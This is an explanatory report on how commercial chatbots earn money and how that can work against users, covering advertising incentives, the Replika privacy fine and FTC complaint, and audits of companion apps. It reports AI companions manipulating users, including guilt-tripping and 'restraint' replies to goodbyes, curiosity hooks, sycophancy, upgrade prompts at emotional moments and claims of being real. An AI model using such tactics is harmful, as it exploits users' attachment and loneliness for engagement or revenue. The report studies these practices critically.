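# Commercial AI chatbots and the risks to their users: privacy, accuracy and manipulation

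## How consumer chatbots earn money, and how that can set them against their users

A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model computes which short piece of text is likely to follow the conversation so far, adds it, and repeats this step until the reply is finished. Each step uses time on expensive chips, so each reply costs money. A chatbot's operator is the company that offers it to the public and decides on its design, price and training.

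Consumer chatbots come in two main forms. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, handle questions and tasks of all kinds. AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, partner or fictional character in a continuing personal conversation. These categories describe the products more than their users, since many people confide in general assistants too.

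General assistants have a very large number of users. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion a week in early December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The Gemini app reached 1 billion in October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) notes that this is a monthly count, which runs higher than a weekly one. In the United States, Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week. The Pew Research Center's figure, reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), is lower: 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. A weekly figure should be the smaller one, so the surveys probably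 differed in their samples or their wording. Together they support only a rough estimate that between half and two-thirds of American adults use these tools.

Companion use is harder to count, because so much of it seems to happen inside general assistants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which reports a May 2026 poll from Elon University, put companion users at 27% of adult internet users in the United States. Its definition is broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 9% of these users reported romantic chat. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the poll, questioned 1,000 of them, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

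The dedicated companion apps have fewer users but much heavier use. In 2024 their users opened them more than ten times as often per month as users opened general assistants, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024). The attachment differs as well. In a study that the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. (People who install Replika are presumably looking for closeness, so the app need not have produced all of that difference.)

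### Where the money comes from

Monetisation is the trade's word for turning use into revenue, and chatbot operators have five main ways of doing it.

A flat subscription charges a fixed monthly fee for use up to a generous limit. Faisal puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 100 million, including business accounts, or roughly one in twelve weekly users. The rest cost money to serve, and the operator earns nothing from them unless it finds another source of revenue.

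In-app purchases are payments through a phone's app store for a subscription or for single extras such as more messages or images. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that AI apps would take in more than $4 billion this way in the first half of 2026, 36% more than in the previous half-year. Companion apps account for little of this revenue. According to Appetizer Mobile (2025), the analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in 2025, which together had earned $82 million in the first half of that year.

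Advertising is the largest potential source of income for chatbot operators. Xinhua reported that Google's search business, which relies on advertising, brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Per month, that is about thirty times what Sensor Tower expected all AI apps together to collect from in-app purchases. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, lists the AI search company Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus as services that had already tried or introduced advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026.

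A chatbot makes a sponsored recommendation because a seller pays its operator a commission for a sale, a click or a mention. An operator that is itself a shop has much the same interest in recommending products, even without a commission. Sensor Tower reports that Amazon customers who use the company's chatbot, Rufus, buy at nearly twice the rate of those who do not, which gives a shop reason to want customers to use one. The figure does not show that Rufus persuades people to buy, because people who are about to buy are also the people with questions about products.

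The last source of income is data. Each user leaves a chat log, the stored record of their conversations with account data attached. An operator can sell chat logs or use them to train its next model, which earns nothing directly but may improve the product. It can also keep the logs and charge advertisers to reach particular kinds of users, identified from what the logs reveal. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a 2026 post by an author signing as "dfewer" on the site of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, points out that an operator can truthfully promise never to show a chat to an advertiser and still sell what the chat reveals about the person.

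Most operators combine several of these sources of revenue. AppGoblin's app-analytics page *Character AI* estimates that the Character.AI iPhone app gets 64% of its revenue from advertisements and the rest from purchases.

### When longer use pays

Engagement means how often, how long and how intensively people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. Critics often accuse operators of pursuing engagement for its own sake. Whether operators have reason to do so depends on how they are paid, as the following calculation illustrates with invented numbers.

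Let a user send *m* messages a month, let each reply cost the operator *c* in computing, and let each message bring in *a* from advertisements. Then

monthly profit from an advertising-funded user = *m* × (*a* − *c*)

monthly profit from a subscriber paying a fee *F* = *F* − *m* × *c*

Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents and the subscription is $20.

| | 300 messages a month | 900 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
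| Advertising at 0.5 cents a message | $0.90 profit | $2.70 profit |
| Advertising at 0.1 cents a message | $0.30 loss | $0.90 loss |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $19.40 profit | $18.20 profit |

When advertising funds a chatbot, longer conversations raise the operator's profit only if each message earns more than it costs. In that case, three times the use means three times the profit. Otherwise, heavy users lose the operator money. Computing costs have been falling, so advertisements that don't cover the cost of a message today could make long conversations profitable later, even if advertisement prices don't rise.

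Heavy use can be profitable under a flat subscription if it makes people less likely to cancel. The usual argument for trusting subscriptions overlooks this and considers only that a heavy user earns the operator $1.20 a month less than a light one, after computing costs. Suppose the light user has a 10% chance of cancelling each month. On average that user stays ten months and yields $194. If the habit of heavy use halves the chance of cancelling, the heavy user stays twenty months and yields $364. Even a small drop in the monthly cancellation rate, from 10% to just under 9.4%, would make up for the extra computing costs. Moving the user to a $40 plan would also cover them many times over. A subscription operator therefore has no reason to want long use for its own sake, but it has a strong reason to want whatever keeps people from leaving, which for a companion app may well be attachment.

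The model is crude, partly because it ignores how much messages differ in value to advertisers. A question about running shoes is valuable to them and an hour of talking about grief probably isn't, so an operator that lives on advertising may care more about steering conversations towards purchases than about prolonging them. The formulas also leave out investors. A company that relies partly on their money has reason to show growing use even where it loses money on each message. Longer use is also not evidence of harm by itself, since people return to things that help them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, which is equally consistent with the product being habit-forming or useful.

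### The advertiser as a second customer

When users pay for a service, the operator has one group of customers to please. When advertisers pay, the operator has to please them too, and dfewer argues that they are the customers "with the real money". The operator still has to keep the service good enough that users stay, because without them it has nothing to sell. Beyond that, it puts extra effort into making the audience more valuable to advertisers, since that is where the revenue is. In the same post, dfewer argues that a user-funded service also satisfies people just enough to keep them paying.

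Users and advertisers often want the same thing. Someone who needs a hotel in Lisbon loses nothing by seeing an advertisement for a suitable one. Their interests conflict when the best answer for the user is a cheaper rival or no purchase at all. If someone asks which laptop to buy, and a new battery would fix their old one, no advertiser pays for the chatbot to say so. The operator can also avoid that answer without adding a false statement. Dfewer names ranking, framing, omission and default choices as ways for money to shape an answer without any of it looking like an advertisement.

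Search engines and social media have lived with this conflict for two decades. Three features of chat make it sharper.

People disclose more to chatbots than to search engines. A search engine can infer an illness from a query, while a chatbot may have the user's own description of the illness, their fear of it and the state of their marriage. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center poll, 39% of companion users had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 73% called themselves open and honest with it, yet only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private.

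A page of search results shows several sources side by side, labels the paid ones and lets the reader choose, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. If a seller has paid for part of that answer, the sales pitch reads as the chatbot's own advice. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* compares the difference to that between reading a textbook and talking with its author, because a chatbot can answer each doubt as the user raises it. The essay cites a review of eight studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But unlike a salesperson, a chatbot can talk to many customers at once and may have read a year of each one's private messages.

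Finally, chatbot conversations are private, which makes bias hard for outsiders to detect. Anyone can look at a billboard, and a researcher can run the same search a thousand times, but a chatbot's answer may depend on the user's history and the exact wording of the question. Only the operator would be able to see a slight tilt towards one brand spread over millions of chats. Personalised social media feeds already have this problem, which researchers can partly get round with test accounts, so chatbots differ from them only in degree. The privacy also harms honest operators, because they can be suspected of bias that users can't check. The same essay mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that its answers contained paid placements, and users have no good way to confirm or dismiss this suspicion.

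### What might hold operators back

The case for the operators starts with reputation. People use a chatbot because they believe its answers, so an operator caught letting advertisers pay to influence those answers would damage the trust its business depends on. Former employees or journalists' tests could expose the practice. OpenAI has publicly committed to what it calls answer independence, the principle that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and breaking such a clear promise would also risk lawsuits.

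Customers also can, and do, switch chatbots. Nearly half of the companion users in the Elon poll regularly used more than one, and Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's share of the audience fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, as Gemini and Claude gained. This competition gives an operator that takes money only from users a selling point, and every scandal at an advertising-funded rival helps it. The essay on Schneier's site is otherwise hostile to the industry, but it also argues that companies that want people to pay for premium chatbots will have to earn their trust.

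Advertising can also be defended because it gives more people access to chatbots. Somebody has to pay for the computing, and most people do not or cannot. In the Elon poll, 28% of companion users with incomes under $50,000 used chatbots daily, against 44% of those with incomes above $100,000. Without advertisements, the free service would probably be worse or smaller, and poorer people would be the ones to lose it. Many users would rather see a labelled advertisement than pay $20 a month, and it is not obvious that anyone should overrule them.

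The access argument seems to be a strong defence of showing advertisements beside an answer. It does not justify payments that alter the answer, because free advice is of little benefit to users if the adviser is secretly working for someone else. Dfewer adds that if only subscribers can avoid the profiling, privacy has become something people buy.

The risk of losing its reputation or its users can deter a company from giving bad advice only if users notice that the advice is bad. People who follow a bad restaurant recommendation find out when they eat there. With advice about insurance, supplements or whether to see a doctor, users may never learn what a disinterested answer would have been, so they have no reason to complain or leave. Attachment also makes it harder to leave, and 24% of the companion users would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

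Search is the closest precedent, and the two sides interpret it differently. Critics argue, for example in an essay on Schneier's site, that Google's results have become worse for users and that paid placements are sometimes indistinguishable from other results. Yet Google reported in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Either the critics exaggerate the decline, or a service can get much worse before people leave. If the critics are right, the risk of losing users restrains operators less than their defenders suppose.

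### Persuasion, manipulation and three questions

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their emotions or weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. A chatbot that urges a smoker to quit and explains the risks is using legitimate persuasion, as is an advertisement that states a price. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the user understood how it worked. A chatbot passes this test if it says, "This hotel is next to the station, and we earn a fee if you book it." If it conceals the fee, it fails even if everything it says about the hotel is true, because the user mistakes a paid recommendation for impartial advice. Telling a lonely user that the chatbot's character will be hurt if they log off also fails. An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative, since "your sister would be glad to hear from you" may also be an excellent reason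 to call her.

Dark patterns and sycophancy can both become manipulative. A dark pattern is a design, such as a cancel button placed five menus deep, that benefits the operator by leading users to do something they did not intend. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. It can arise in training without anyone planning it.

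Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of language model users had felt manipulated. In the companion poll, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times wanted to keep them talking. These are users' impressions, which can overstate or understate manipulation, because users may mistake honest advice for pressure or fail to notice manipulation that succeeds.

Three questions help determine whether a chatbot's business model has harmed a user. What did the operator gain, in money or in use that it could turn into money? What did the user lose, whether in money, privacy, health, accurate information or time they would rather have spent otherwise? And did the operator's pursuit of that gain cause the loss? The last question is the hardest to answer. A chatbot might give a paying subscriber dangerous medical advice, but a free model from a university might have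 made the same mistake. The fact that a harm occurred in a commercial product is therefore very little evidence of a commercial cause. An experiment that changes only the commercial instruction in the same model is good evidence of one, and so are internal documents in which a company weighs harm against revenue.

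## Replika: companionship by subscription and the Italian privacy fine

Replika is an AI companion that the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017. Luka earns its money from users rather than advertisers, so the app is a good test of whether subscriptions keep an operator acting in its users' interests. Replika grew out of a chatbot that served as a memorial to a dead artist, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to give lonely people a supportive friend who would always be there, as Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*.

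### The free friend and the paid partner

Anyone can talk to a Replika for free. Luka charged $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life for additional features, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Subscribers could choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and could call it by voice. Until February 2023, they could also engage in erotic role play, exchanging sexual messages with the companion in character. In-app purchases changed its looks or personality. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion, so the paid romantic features were a large part of what Luka sold.

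In early 2023 Luka took in around $2 million a month from extras such as voice chats, according to Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. If all of that had come from monthly subscriptions, Luka would have had about 100,000 subscribers, compared with the 2.5 million active users reported by De Freitas and colleagues. Cheaper annual plans would mean more subscribers, but paying users were probably still a minority, and Luka's income depended on persuading more free users to pay.

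The prices favour long commitments. A one-year subscription costs as much as three and a half single months, and a lifetime subscription as much as fifteen. Someone who has bought a lifetime subscription can no longer put pressure on Luka by cancelling.

Most of the evidence about how Luka moved people from the free friend to the paid partner comes from its critics. In January 2025, three advocacy groups described the prompts to upgrade in a complaint to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Chow's account of the complaint, a companion would send a free user a blurred "romantic" image, and clicking it opened an offer of the premium version. The groups also allege that companions sent messages about upgrading when a conversation was especially emotional or sexual.

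Upgrade prompts exist only to raise revenue, so if the allegations are true, Luka's motive was almost certainly commercial. It is less clear whether Luka timed the prompts for moments when users were least able to refuse. Romance was itself the paid feature, so a simple rule that offered the upgrade whenever a free user asked for romance would also produce prompts mostly at emotionally charged moments. Knowing Luka's internal rules for showing the prompts would resolve this.

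Luka told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that the paywall put adult content out of the reach of minors, and later that paying by card would serve as an extra age check. Both statements appear in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed its main investigation. A card requirement probably does keep many children out, but because it also brings in money, it is weak evidence of how Luka would choose if safety and revenue conflicted.

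### The Italian order and the end of erotic role play

The investigation had begun with an emergency order on 2 February 2023, when the authority told Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives the grounds. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were underage. App store reviewers had complained of sexually inappropriate content. The authority also reasoned that features meant to affect a person's mood could increase the risks to vulnerable users.

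The order applied only to data from Italy and did not require Luka to remove any feature. Luka blocked access from Italy but also removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* connects it with users' complaints that companions came on too strong and even became abusive. Both the order and the complaints may have contributed. Customers reportedly did not know why the feature was removed or how long the change would last.

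Companions that had gone along with sexual messages now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject". *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had turned to Replika out of loneliness during the pandemic. According to The Standard's *When your AI chatbot stops loving you back*, he and his companion, Lily Rose, had been together for three years and had "married" in the app. Her sudden refusals devastated him. Other users wrote on Reddit of heartbreak and of being in crisis, and moderators there posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

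On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, but did not give new users that option.

### What attachment lets an operator do

De Freitas and colleagues used the episode as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023, and used software to classify the emotion in each. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, while in the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by one point. A later update that added a feature produced no such jump.

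Posts containing phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, although 32 of those blamed the change in Replika. Software of this kind evidently overcounts distress, and people who post on a forum during a crisis are unlikely to be typical of Replika's users. The posts show that some users suffered and blamed Luka's decision, but not how many.

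Users also reacted as customers. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, which was about five times the number of posts that suggested mental health problems.

Disappointment at losing a valued product would explain some of this, so the team tried to separate it from grief. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used would cease to exist. On a scale of 0 to 100, they expected about as much disappointment at losing their favourite app (75.4) as at losing Replika (74.9). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than their favourite brand (47) or any app or car, though less than a pet (75). Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official forums, which are likely to attract its most devoted customers.

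The researchers acknowledge that forum posts can't prove that an update causes grief, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 | 39.0 |

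Because participants were randomly assigned an update to imagine, the coldness must have caused the difference in their answers, though these may not match how people would feel after a real update. The offer to restore the companion reduced mourning but was far from eliminating it. Among people who imagined no change, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Even an improvement could increase mourning. In a further experiment with 302 users, mourning was 40 among those who imagined that their companion could now love over 600 other users at once, compared with 14 among those who imagined no change.

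The researchers attribute users' grief to a feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual, which helps explain the operator's power. A dissatisfied customer of a general assistant can take the same question to a rival, but only Luka can supply Lily Rose. Luka can change her overnight and could also raise the price of keeping her. A supplementary study found a stronger link between a changed companion and mourning among people who had invested more, as measured by their subscriptions, so Luka's best customers may also be the most likely to grieve when it changes their companions.

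Luka did not obviously profit from using this power in 2023. Customers reacted angrily to the removal and demanded refunds, and within two months Luka had partly backed down. The harm came from a product decision made under regulatory pressure, but Luka was also selling the attachment that made the change so painful.

### The fine of 5 million euros

The Garante lifted its block in June 2023 on conditions that included an age check and a clearer privacy policy. In February 2024 it formally accused Luka of three sets of breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. It had earlier indirectly disputed the Garante's jurisdiction by saying it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The Garante rejected this claim because Luka supplied no company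 name, address or registration to support it.

In its April 2025 decision, the Italian regulator assessed Luka's conduct as of 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order. The first breach concerned the legal basis for using people's data. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds for each use, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and must identify that ground before the use begins. Luka's privacy policy mentioned services that users had requested, consent and anything else the law authorised, but did not connect any of these to a particular use.

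It gave no basis for using data to develop the language model behind Replika. Luka said it used users' reactions to messages, their ratings of conversations and short snippets of chat, after removing names and other identifiers. It claimed a legitimate interest in doing so, which is another of the six grounds. But the assessment making this claim was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had identified the basis in time. The authority did not decide whether a legitimate interest would have been enough, so the fine does not establish that training a model on intimate chats is unlawful in itself. The authority opened a second investigation into how Luka trained the model.

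The second breach was a lack of transparency. The policy existed only in English, although Luka offered the app in Italy. It gave no storage periods and did not make clear that the service was for adults only. It also suggested that Luka transferred data to the United States and made automated decisions about users, but Luka denied both in its letters. The authority took those denials as proof that the policy had misled people.

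The third breach was the absence of age checks. Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age gate before the order, but the authority found no verification at registration or during use. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the data it needs. The authority reasoned that a service for adults does not need children's data, so Luka collected too much by failing to keep children out. To show how serious this was, the authority cited the press reports and cases of self-harm that foreign media had associated with the chatbot.

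The authority dropped one charge, concerning children's consent, reasoning that Luka had never offered Replika to minors. That was a generous reading, because according to the authority's own 2023 order, Luka's terms at the time let people under 18 use the app with a parent's permission.

By April 2025 Luka had corrected its account of the legal bases, but users could still get around the age check. Those who failed it could try again in a private browser window with a different email address, even an invented one, and those who had lied about their age could later enter their true date of birth and keep their access. The authority gave Luka thirty days to fix the age check and the remaining faults in the policy.

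The Garante's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, announced the fine of 5 million euros, which was about $5.6 million, or nearly three months of Luka's revenue at the rate of early 2023. Luka did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The authority's notice describes an appeal as pending, and no ruling on it appears to be public. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the authority's 15 million euro fine against OpenAI in a similar case, almost entirely on one procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports. That judgment makes Luka's fine look less secure, though it does not decide the company's appeal.

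None of the three breaches concerns manipulation. In 2023 the authority was worried about the app's effect on people's moods, but it fined Luka for inadequate privacy documentation and a lack of age checks. These failures may have saved Luka money or brought it more users, but the decision contains no finding that Luka committed them for that reason.

### The complaint in the United States

The American complaint does allege manipulation. In it, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, three groups that campaign on technology and its effects on young people, asked the FTC to investigate Luka for unfair and deceptive practices. Adam Billen of Encode called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

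According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from customers who did not exist, some with real people's social media handles attached. An investigator could check these allegations more easily than the others in the complaint, by finding out whether the customers in the testimonials exist.

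The other part concerns design, including the upgrade prompts. The groups argue that Luka makes its companions as human-like as possible so that users become dependent. The companions have made-up life stories and keep a "diary" of supposed feelings. Chow cites a 2023 study in which companions gave users presents and brought up confessions of love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. A defender could reply that people who install a companion app want a companion that behaves like a person. Human-like design is good evidence of manipulation only where it misleads users about what they are talking to, or where Luka uses their attachment to get time or money they would not otherwise have given.

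Luka did not answer Chow's requests for comment. Kuyda had told *The Washington Post* in 2024, in response to earlier criticism of what the chatbots said to users, that no company can foresee everything people say in a chat and that the technology had improved greatly. Neither point addresses the advertisements or the prompts.

The complaint is a request for an investigation, and the FTC appears to have taken no public action on it. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued in 2024 that regulators should not sort emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones, which suggests little sympathy for a case based on dependence. In September 2025, however, the FTC began to collect information from companies that offer AI companions about their advertising, safety and data handling. The inquiry, set out in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), concerns the industry and makes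 no finding about Replika.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Luka advertises Replika as a relief from loneliness, and some research supports the claim. De Freitas and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, in which Replika users reported less loneliness and greater well-being, and one from 2024 in which users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. If even a few of the reports about suicidal thoughts are accurate, the benefit is large, and a regulator considering closing such an app should take it seriously.

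Users' reports cannot show how often Replika helps. People who found it useless and deleted it do not fill in the questionnaire, and those who stayed might have felt better anyway as a bad period in their lives passed. The evidence of harm has the same problem. Chow mentions studies that associate Replika with addiction and social anxiety, but anxious people may be more likely to install it. De Freitas and colleagues make this objection to the research on dependence, and it applies equally to happy users' reports.

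Experiments can avoid this problem by comparing people who use a companion with similar people who do not. In 2024, De Freitas and colleagues reported causal evidence of this kind that AI companions reduce loneliness. Such a result applies only to the app and period tested, so it does not show whether the relief lasts through years of use, or whether users see less of their friends in the meantime. It also would not justify advertising Replika as therapy, because feeling less lonely is different from recovering from depression.

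## What companion apps say when users try to leave

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, as they would to a person. An operator that wants them to stay can therefore respond before they leave. Three of the researchers who studied Replika's grieving users later examined how companion apps respond, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). They first counted goodbyes by searching three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl".

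Goodbyes appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a recent companion app for wellbeing. They appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations in the team's own earlier experiment. The paper's summary, that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye, fits only Cleverbot. Across all three collections, the share is about 13% of conversations. It rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half in the longest ones. Part of that rise may come from the search method, because the search covered whole conversations and longer ones have more words to match.

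### An audit of six apps

The team then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps on Google's app store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye drawn at random from a fixed list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated and the goodbyes were scripted.

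Two of the authors read each reply and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

Together the first five apps gave 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes, or 37.4%. An early version of the paper reported 43% of 1,200 goodbyes across six apps, and the later version still has "nearly half" in its discussion. Leaving out Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies, would have raised the average, so the counts themselves must have been revised. With Flourish included, the current figure would be 31%.

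If people say goodbye on these five apps about as often as they did in the three collections, roughly one conversation in twenty would end with a manipulative reply. People who have long conversations would get one far more often.

The authors sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
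| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: staying will bring a reward | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint: the user may not leave | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
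| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The two readers almost always agreed, so they were applying a consistent rule, but the rule is open to dispute. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Even if premature exit is considered harmless, at least 246 replies out of 1,000 used another tactic.

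### Why people stayed

To test whether the messages work, the team ran preregistered experiments, publishing their analysis plans in advance. In the main one, in May 2025, the team had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion it had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply, either a kind, neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The team measured engagement by how many seconds they stayed and how many messages and words they sent.

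All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. Fear of missing out worked best. People who received that message sent 3.60 more messages on average before leaving and stayed 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. The tactic therefore added a little over three short messages and less than a minute and a half. The often-quoted "up to 14 times" comes from this comparison. It refers to the increase over the neutral group, and the total was nearly sixteen times as high. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing after it.

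The researchers paid the participants, who had not decided for themselves to leave, so the experiment is an imperfect test of whether these messages override a real wish to go. Evidence from 250 of the conversations that continued partly eases this concern. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%. One person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

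Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The team then tested whether each feeling accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity did when the reply appealed to fear of missing out, but guilt and expected enjoyment did not under any tactic. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort.

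This sort of analysis is weaker than the experiment it is based on, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but not the feelings. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, makes the result on enjoyment more convincing. After a 15-minute chat, those who got the fear-of-missing-out message rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got a neutral farewell. Their enjoyment ratings were almost the same, at 57 and 58, so enjoyment can't be the reason the message kept people chatting. The message also worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so this tactic does not seem to need much attachment, although tactics that appeal to guilt might.

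A chatbot that promises a departing user "one more thing" has usually not composed it yet. Making people curious is not harmful in itself, and novelists do it with cliffhangers, but they have already written the next chapter. De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk on the same research, adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to continue out of curiosity. The tactic therefore fails the practical test for legitimate persuasion, which is that its influence should not weaken once people see through it.

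### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply on an imaginary app from a company called Companiona. They rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using the app, whether they would speak badly of it and whether the company should be liable. The table shows their average answers next to the results of the experiment with Jessie.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using | Would speak badly of it | Company liable |
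|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

Restraint and emotional neglect did badly on all three ratings. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to leave and to complain. Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic and had no statistically significant drawback, so an operator that cared only about engagement would have good reason to prefer it.

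De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting manipulation of this kind. Participants in his own study did rate the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than the neutral one when the researchers asked them, but they didn't hold it against the company.

All of these people were judging an app they had never used. Someone who has used a companion app for three years might forgive a needy goodbye, or even like it. The closest thing to a spontaneous reaction came after the experiment with Jessie, when a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit and others in the discussion called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

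### Quarrels that lead to a paywall

Brief chats with strangers can't show how such messages affect people in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, for about a month to two years. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, while others used ChatGPT, Claude or another general assistant as a partner.

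Chen and Hiniker found what they call "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Some patterns manufacture intimacy. Companions proposed marriage, sided with the user in every dispute and insisted that they were real. Other patterns foster dependence. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly each morning whether she truly loved him, and many companions ended nearly every message with another question.

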